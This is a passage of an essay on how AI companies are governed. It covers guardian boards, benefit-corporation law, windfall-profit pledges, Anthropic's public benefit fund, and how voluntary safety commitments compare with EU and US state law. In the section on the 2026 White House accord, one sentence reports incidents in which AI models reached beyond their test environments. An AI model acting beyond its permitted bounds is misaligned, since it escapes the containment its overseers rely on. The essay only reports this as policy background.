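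Three companies are very few to generalise from, as Fried and Reiter partly acknowledge. Anthropic has had no such crisis, and Ben & Jerry's went twenty years before its own. Fried and Reiter also exclude Patagonia, which has a mission-minded controlling owner but no outside investors, and Novo Nordisk, whose controlling foundation wants much the same things as its investors. These exclusions make sense for a study of what happens when guardians and investors want different things, but they leave a sample in which a clash was likely. Successes are also easy to miss, because a board that quietly talks an owner out of closing a factory rarely makes the news. The cases give investors good reason to be wary, but we can't tell from them how often guardians fail.

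Fried and Reiter expect a kill switch to deter Anthropic's guardians from going too far, but it also makes them more likely to do too little. They wrote this when stockholders held the switch. Anthropic's founders and staff own a lot of stock, but many of them also joined for the mission, so it is hard to predict how they would use it. Fried and Reiter also doubt that guardians at one or two companies can do much for the public, because competitors will take any profitable opportunity that a company with guardians declines.

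### Guardians who give way

Altman's return also supports the more common criticism that profit wins. The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) applies Hart and Zingales's idea to AI companies. It argues that these companies have guarded against the shareholders who worried Hart and Zingales but have left themselves open to "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers with a large stake in future profits. AI companies depend unusually heavily on scarce researchers and on the computing power of a few technology giants. Microsoft and OpenAI's staff reversed the board's decision within days, though neither could outvote the board.

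Anthropic's accounts give some idea of how much leverage its suppliers might have. Zinner reports that after the listing Amazon owned 14.6 per cent of the company and Google 13.4 per cent, in shares with no vote on general matters. But Google also sells Anthropic computing capacity and finances part of its growth. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, and about $70.7 billion of that falls due within twelve months. Its contracts with suppliers set when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner stresses that this does not show any supplier has used those rights to pressure Anthropic. Still, directors elected by the trust have to make sure the company can pay its bills, as any other directors would, and a long safety delay would make that harder.

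Andrew Muchin Goldblatt (2026), in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, makes a legal version of the criticism about OpenAI. Delaware designed the public benefit corporation for businesses adding a social purpose, and the law protects directors who give up some profit for that purpose. OpenAI started with the mission and adopted the form to make profit legitimate, so the same law now protects its directors when they give up some of the mission for profit. Delaware also lets a company shield its directors from personal liability for many poor decisions, and a court has no benchmark for judging how they balance profit against a goal as broad as benefiting humanity. Experts made a similar point about Anthropic in the Associated Press article *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), saying that the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society.

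Fried and Reiter fear that OpenAI's guardians will sacrifice investors to the mission, and Goldblatt fears the reverse. Both fears can be justified, because the structure gives directors great freedom to favor either. Their choices depend largely on who they are and who is pressing them. Goldblatt thinks steady commercial pressure is the greater danger, since it may never produce a single decision large enough to trigger a formal veto.

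Goldblatt's evidence is how OpenAI and Anthropic responded to the Pentagon's demands in February 2026. OpenAI had the more elaborate structure but did not visibly resist, while Anthropic had a thinner one and refused. Goldblatt concludes that Anthropic refused because of its leaders' conviction, not its corporate form. One comparison is weak support for that conclusion, and the form may have helped, since a chief executive whom ordinary investors could easily dismiss might have been less willing to risk the company. Goldblatt's explanation would not reassure Friedman either, because the public cannot choose executives for their convictions and has no say in who succeeds them.

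### Whose money, and who gives it away

The legitimacy objection is weaker when a company gives money away than when it decides how much risk strangers should bear, because people who receive nothing from a donor are no worse off than before. But it still matters whose money the donor is spending. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) sets out the most developed proposal for such giving, in which AI companies would promise, before any of them has a serious prospect of extreme profits, to donate part of such profits for the benefit of humanity.

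The promise works like an income tax, with rates that rise as the company's profit grows relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The paper's example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars.

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Profit in this band | Rate | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
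| Up to 0.1% | $268 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $2,412 billion | 1% | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $2,320 billion | 20% | $464 billion |
| Total | $5,000 billion | | $488.12 billion |

The company gives away a little under 10 per cent of that year's profit. It would give away 50 per cent of any profit above 10 per cent of gross world product.

O'Keefe and colleagues think American company law allows such a promise because courts defer to directors on charitable giving and judge a decision by how it looked at the time. In 2019, extreme profits looked very unlikely. Assuming a 1 per cent chance of them and a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, they put the expected cost at $649 million in 2010 dollars, about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. Discounting their figures over forty years in the usual way gives about $1 billion, which does not change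 the argument. They compare the promise to stock options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million, and nobody thinks his later gain of more than $5.3 billion made the grant unlawful.

This argument weakens the longer a company waits to sign. Once investors have paid a high price for shares because they expect enormous profits, a promise to give away a fifth of those profits is no longer cheap. Investors who buy after the promise have less reason to object, since they can pay less for the shares.

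O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a tax might be better than their clause, but they prefer to start with the clause because it requires persuading individual companies, "not political majorities". Friedman objected to bypassing political majorities in this way. Their other reason is more persuasive. Automation may put people out of work in many countries, but most taxes are spent in the country that collects them. A call-centre worker in Manila who loses her job to an American model cannot vote in American elections. She would have no say under the clause either, but it could at least send her money. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who would distribute it. They want distributors whom the public regards as legitimate and with whom developers feel comfortable, but the public and developers may not favour the same people.

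OpenAI's foundation owns a stake in the business. Friedman made an exception for charitable organisations, so he would have had little objection to the foundation spending its own money. The foundation's directors choose who receives the money, and most of these directors also sit on the board of the business. Because higher profits make the foundation's shares more valuable, there is a risk that a director who is unsure about a dangerous but lucrative release will justify it by reasoning that the money will do good.

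Anthropic's founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity. Friedman would have objected even less to this, since it is their own property and they presumably choose the causes themselves. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven holds about 240 million ordinary shares, so the pledged shares would be worth about $112 billion at the offer price of $83. The gifts would not weaken the founders' control of the company, since they could give away 98 per cent of their shares and still have a say over the controlling vote. *Five Percent, If* (Token Runner, 2026) quotes the company's announcement that about half of Anthropic's employees have pledged shares too. Anthropic matches those pledges at the other shareholders' expense.

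Shareholders also pay for Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5 per cent of the company's shares to the fund, with stockholders' approval, and lets the board add 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. The first 5 per cent was worth about $70 billion at the offer price. Public investors could read about the fund before they bought shares, so Friedman's complaint on the owners' behalf applies mainly to earlier shareholders who voted against it. Anthropic says it keeps projects with commercial value, such as discounts for nonprofits, outside the fund, which makes the fund harder to dismiss as window-dressing.

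The fund would be more generous than the Windfall Clause until profit reached about $3.4 trillion. In the 2060 example, a company with $1 trillion in profit would owe only about $7 billion under the clause, while a 5 per cent owner's share would be $50 billion. But O'Keefe and colleagues wanted a commitment that others could enforce, and Anthropic wholly owns its fund. Three days after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money. Anthropic has suggested that the fund might help workers who lose out to AI, possibly through direct payments. Unless it lets outsiders choose the recipients, Anthropic will decide which of the workers displaced by its own models to compensate.

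## Voluntary commitments compared with law

Anthropic can change most of its promises on its own. In February 2026 it withdrew one of the best known, a pledge to stop developing a model if it could not make the model safe enough. A law would have been harder to escape, but how much harder depends on who writes it, who can change it, who checks compliance and what happens to a company that breaks it.

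### Promises from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, securing model weights (the parameters a model learns in training), and reporting publicly on what models could and could not do. They would last until regulation covered the same issues. Wang, Huang and colleagues note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) that the White House set no penalties and had no way to monitor compliance. Much of the wording was also vague. For example, the companies committed "generally" to protecting children, but nobody defined what would count as doing so.

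Anthropic wrote its own rules the same year, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy matched each level of dangerous capability with a set of safeguards and required a pause if the safeguards were not ready. The board could amend it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In the February 2026 version, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if other developers did not. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would no longer be able to do useful safety research. It also said that one company could not achieve some of the strictest safeguards by itself, and that the political climate had turned against regulation.

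Hart and Zingales saw the same difficulty for any company with less scrupulous competitors. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and a promise to pause does little if it lapses once pausing becomes expensive.

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). The signers accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February change. More than a thousand people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some signers were accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, so they presumably objected more to inconsistency than to speed. The statement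 is better evidence that people have stopped trusting Anthropic's promises than that its models are more dangerous than its rivals'.

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond test environments. According to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*,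 reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while the presidential adviser David Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by December 31, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and "will aim" to have its board committee review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The signatories also work out the safety standards among themselves, whereas financial auditors, though chosen by the companies they audit, apply accounting standards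 that no company can write for itself.

### How well companies kept the 2023 promises

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for evidence in what the sixteen companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on about three-quarters of them. The whole team settled the rest.

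| Share of indicators met | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 47% | Palantir |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 40% | Scale AI |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

The companies averaged 53 per cent. They did worst on protecting model weights, where at least ten of the sixteen scored zero. The paper gives the average score for protecting weights as 17 per cent in one place and 23 per cent in another, because it credits Palantir in only one of them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that they shared information about risks privately with the government, and no company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

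A company may score low only because it did not disclose what it did. Only one of the eight commitments required publication, and a company has good reason not to describe how it guards its weights. High scores can mislead too. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Friedman would have recognised this as window-dressing, since companies describe what their products can do in order to sell them. The study does not show how much the companies would have done without the commitments, but it found that, more than a year after most of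 them signed, an outsider could confirm only about half of what they had promised.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union has the broadest binding rules. Since August 2025 the EU AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models there to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models, by default those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, must also test their models, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks to the public and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

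California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls it the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from developers of frontier models, the most capable ones. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

The law firm Davis Polk explains that from January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks, follow them and report incidents. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*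 reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90 per cent, so a first violation will cost a developer at most $1 million and a later one at most $3 million.

| Rule | Who writes it | Who can change it | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 commitments | White House and companies | Each company can withdraw | Nobody in particular | Bad publicity |
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic | Its board | Mainly Anthropic | Bad publicity |
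| 2026 Accord | White House and six companies | The signatories | Company's auditor and board committee | Bad publicity, White House displeasure |
| EU AI Act | EU legislators | EU legislators | European Commission | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; possible withdrawal of the model |
| SB 53 | State legislators; company writes its own plan | Legislators; company can revise its plan | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
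| RAISE Act (from 2027) | State legislators; company writes its own framework | Legislators; company can revise its framework | Attorney general and new state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

A company that lies about a voluntary commitment may face a lawsuit for deceiving customers or investors, but it can usually avoid one by openly changing the commitment.

Under SB 53, a company writes its own promise, which the law then makes enforceable. In the three-month case, where early release earns $1 billion and exposes strangers to a 2 per cent risk of disaster, the law would require a delay only if the company's own plan required the tests first. Even then, the company could revise the plan if it published the change and its reasons. A $1 million penalty would hardly matter beside a $1 billion gain. The European fine might matter, since 3 per cent of a $50 billion turnover is $1.5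 billion.

Federal officials have challenged state AI laws but have not displaced them. After a presidential order in December 2025, the Department of Justice created a task force solely to challenge state laws that conflict with federal AI policy. In April 2026 the department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by automated systems. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* suggests the department turned to litigation because attempts to override state laws through Congress had failed.

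Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes another attempt, a House draft from June. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September senators were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws but impose a duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models. Congress has enacted neither, and an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 still applies. Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects this to leave the patchwork of state laws in place, though it could bring a federal standard.

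### The case for public control

Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, argues in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025) that history gives the public good reason not to rely on companies' promises. He writes that companies have profited from selling tobacco, asbestos, opioids and leaded petrol, and that shareholders have often made back more than they invested in companies that never paid for the damage they did. He compares business to a badly refereed football match, in which even the cleanest players are committing fouls by the second half. He also points out that people invented limited liability, just as they invented AI, so society is entitled to decide how companies may use both.

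Strine would begin with strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its AI causes even if it took reasonable care. Careful companies might get a defence once there are reliable ways to prove that a system is safe. If the company could not pay, victims could pursue the companies that own it and ultimately the individual investors.

In the three-month case, this would change the executives' decision without asking them to make social policy. A 2 per cent chance of losing a company worth $100 billion is an expected loss of $2 billion, twice what the company would earn by releasing early, so executives who care only about profit would wait. If early release earned $3 billion, they would release early unless investors were liable for the rest of the $200 billion in damage. The expected loss would then be $4 billion, and waiting would again be more profitable. Friedman could accept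 this arrangement, because the legislature decides what the company must pay for harm and the company pursues profit. It works less well if nobody can prove what caused a disaster, or if the damage exceeds everything the investors own.

The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita argued in 2023 and 2024 that corporate governance cannot replace public control of catastrophic risk. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who were on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman, came to a similar view from experience. They wrote in The Economist in 2024 that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. They lost that dispute and are hardly neutral, but their board had unusually strong formal powers and still could not make the dismissal last. *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance*, a 2024 forum essay, also predicted that profit would undermine companies' internal safeguards, and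 called for closer scrutiny of their policy work.

Strine recommends that boards set up a committee for the main risks of their industry, which is close to the accord's terms. He wants these committees to work alongside outside regulation.

### The case for letting companies lead

Jade Leung, then a researcher on AI governance at Oxford, argued in 2018 that companies were better placed than governments to lead. She said companies had the experts and resources and operated across borders, while governments moved slowly and tended to put national interests first.

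Events since then partly support her. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but its duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. In the United States, the chief judge of the federal court in northern California recently asked whether Congress's "inability to pass laws" would leave the courts to work out how to regulate AI, according to Law360's *Federal Bar Discussion Looks At Courts' Role In Regulating AI*. The accord's signatories gave themselves about three months to hire auditors. Friedman treated appeals to urgency as a way to bypass the majority, but somebody has to decide what to do with a finished model while the legislature debates.

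Leung's argument is about companies' ability to set policy, so it doesn't answer Friedman's objection that they lack the authority to do so. A company with the best experts could lend them to a regulator, although a regulator that depends on them may adopt the company's view of the problem. How quickly a company can make a promise also matters less if nobody can check whether the company has kept it.

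Governments can also misuse their power over AI. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had done so to Anthropic, and an administration hostile to a company could do more harm if it had the power to block models that the Senate draft would grant. The Justice Department makes a comparable complaint about Colorado. In Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), a senior official accuses the state of coercing companies into building a political ideology into their products.

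These are good reasons to write government powers narrowly and let courts review their use, but weaker reasons to rely on voluntary commitments, because officials can pressure companies without any statute. A company that gives in to a private threat has no formal decision to challenge in court. Anthropic, by contrast, could challenge its supply-chain label because Congress had limited the Pentagon's powers, although the company has so far lost one of its two cases.

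### Lobbying and bargaining with the President

A company that asks for a law and obeys whatever the legislature passes largely meets the legitimacy objection, because the decision is made by people whom voters can remove. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Anthropic already published a safety policy, so the law required little change from it and obliged its rivals to publish something similar. Its endorsement was ordinary self-interest, but the legislature could have rejected the bill.

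The legitimacy objection also applies to laws that a company's money helped shape. Strine notes that corporations have spent heavily on American politics since the Supreme Court lifted limits in 2010, mostly to influence regulation. He would ban corporate gifts to partisan committees and allow other political spending only under a plan approved by a supermajority of shareholders. Shareholder approval would answer the agency objection but not the legitimacy objection, so the ban matters more here. Toner and McCauley also warned that established companies may seek rules that keep out newcomers. California and New York reduce that danger by reserving the heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. A company that helps defeat a safety bill has the weakest case for defending a risky release on the grounds that it broke no law.

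The accord has more political authority than a promise a company makes alone, because an elected president asked for it and published it. But Congress did not vote on it, courts cannot enforce it, and the companies will write the detailed standards. The officials overseeing it also have a lot of discretion. Stan names Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic, as a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the deadlines. Anthropic now has reasons to please him that are unrelated to model safety, even if he is fair.

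Some of the administration's arrangements are also secret. Under an executive order of June 2, 2026, it developed a separate, voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. In September, advocates of AI regulation asked Trump to publish the framework. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), objected to a confidential process that gave the government priority access. Voters cannot judge how well officials bargained for them without reading the terms.

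According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Congress could require the audits, decide who is qualified to conduct them and make the results public. For now, a company that misses the January deadline breaks a promise to the President, which he can choose to overlook.
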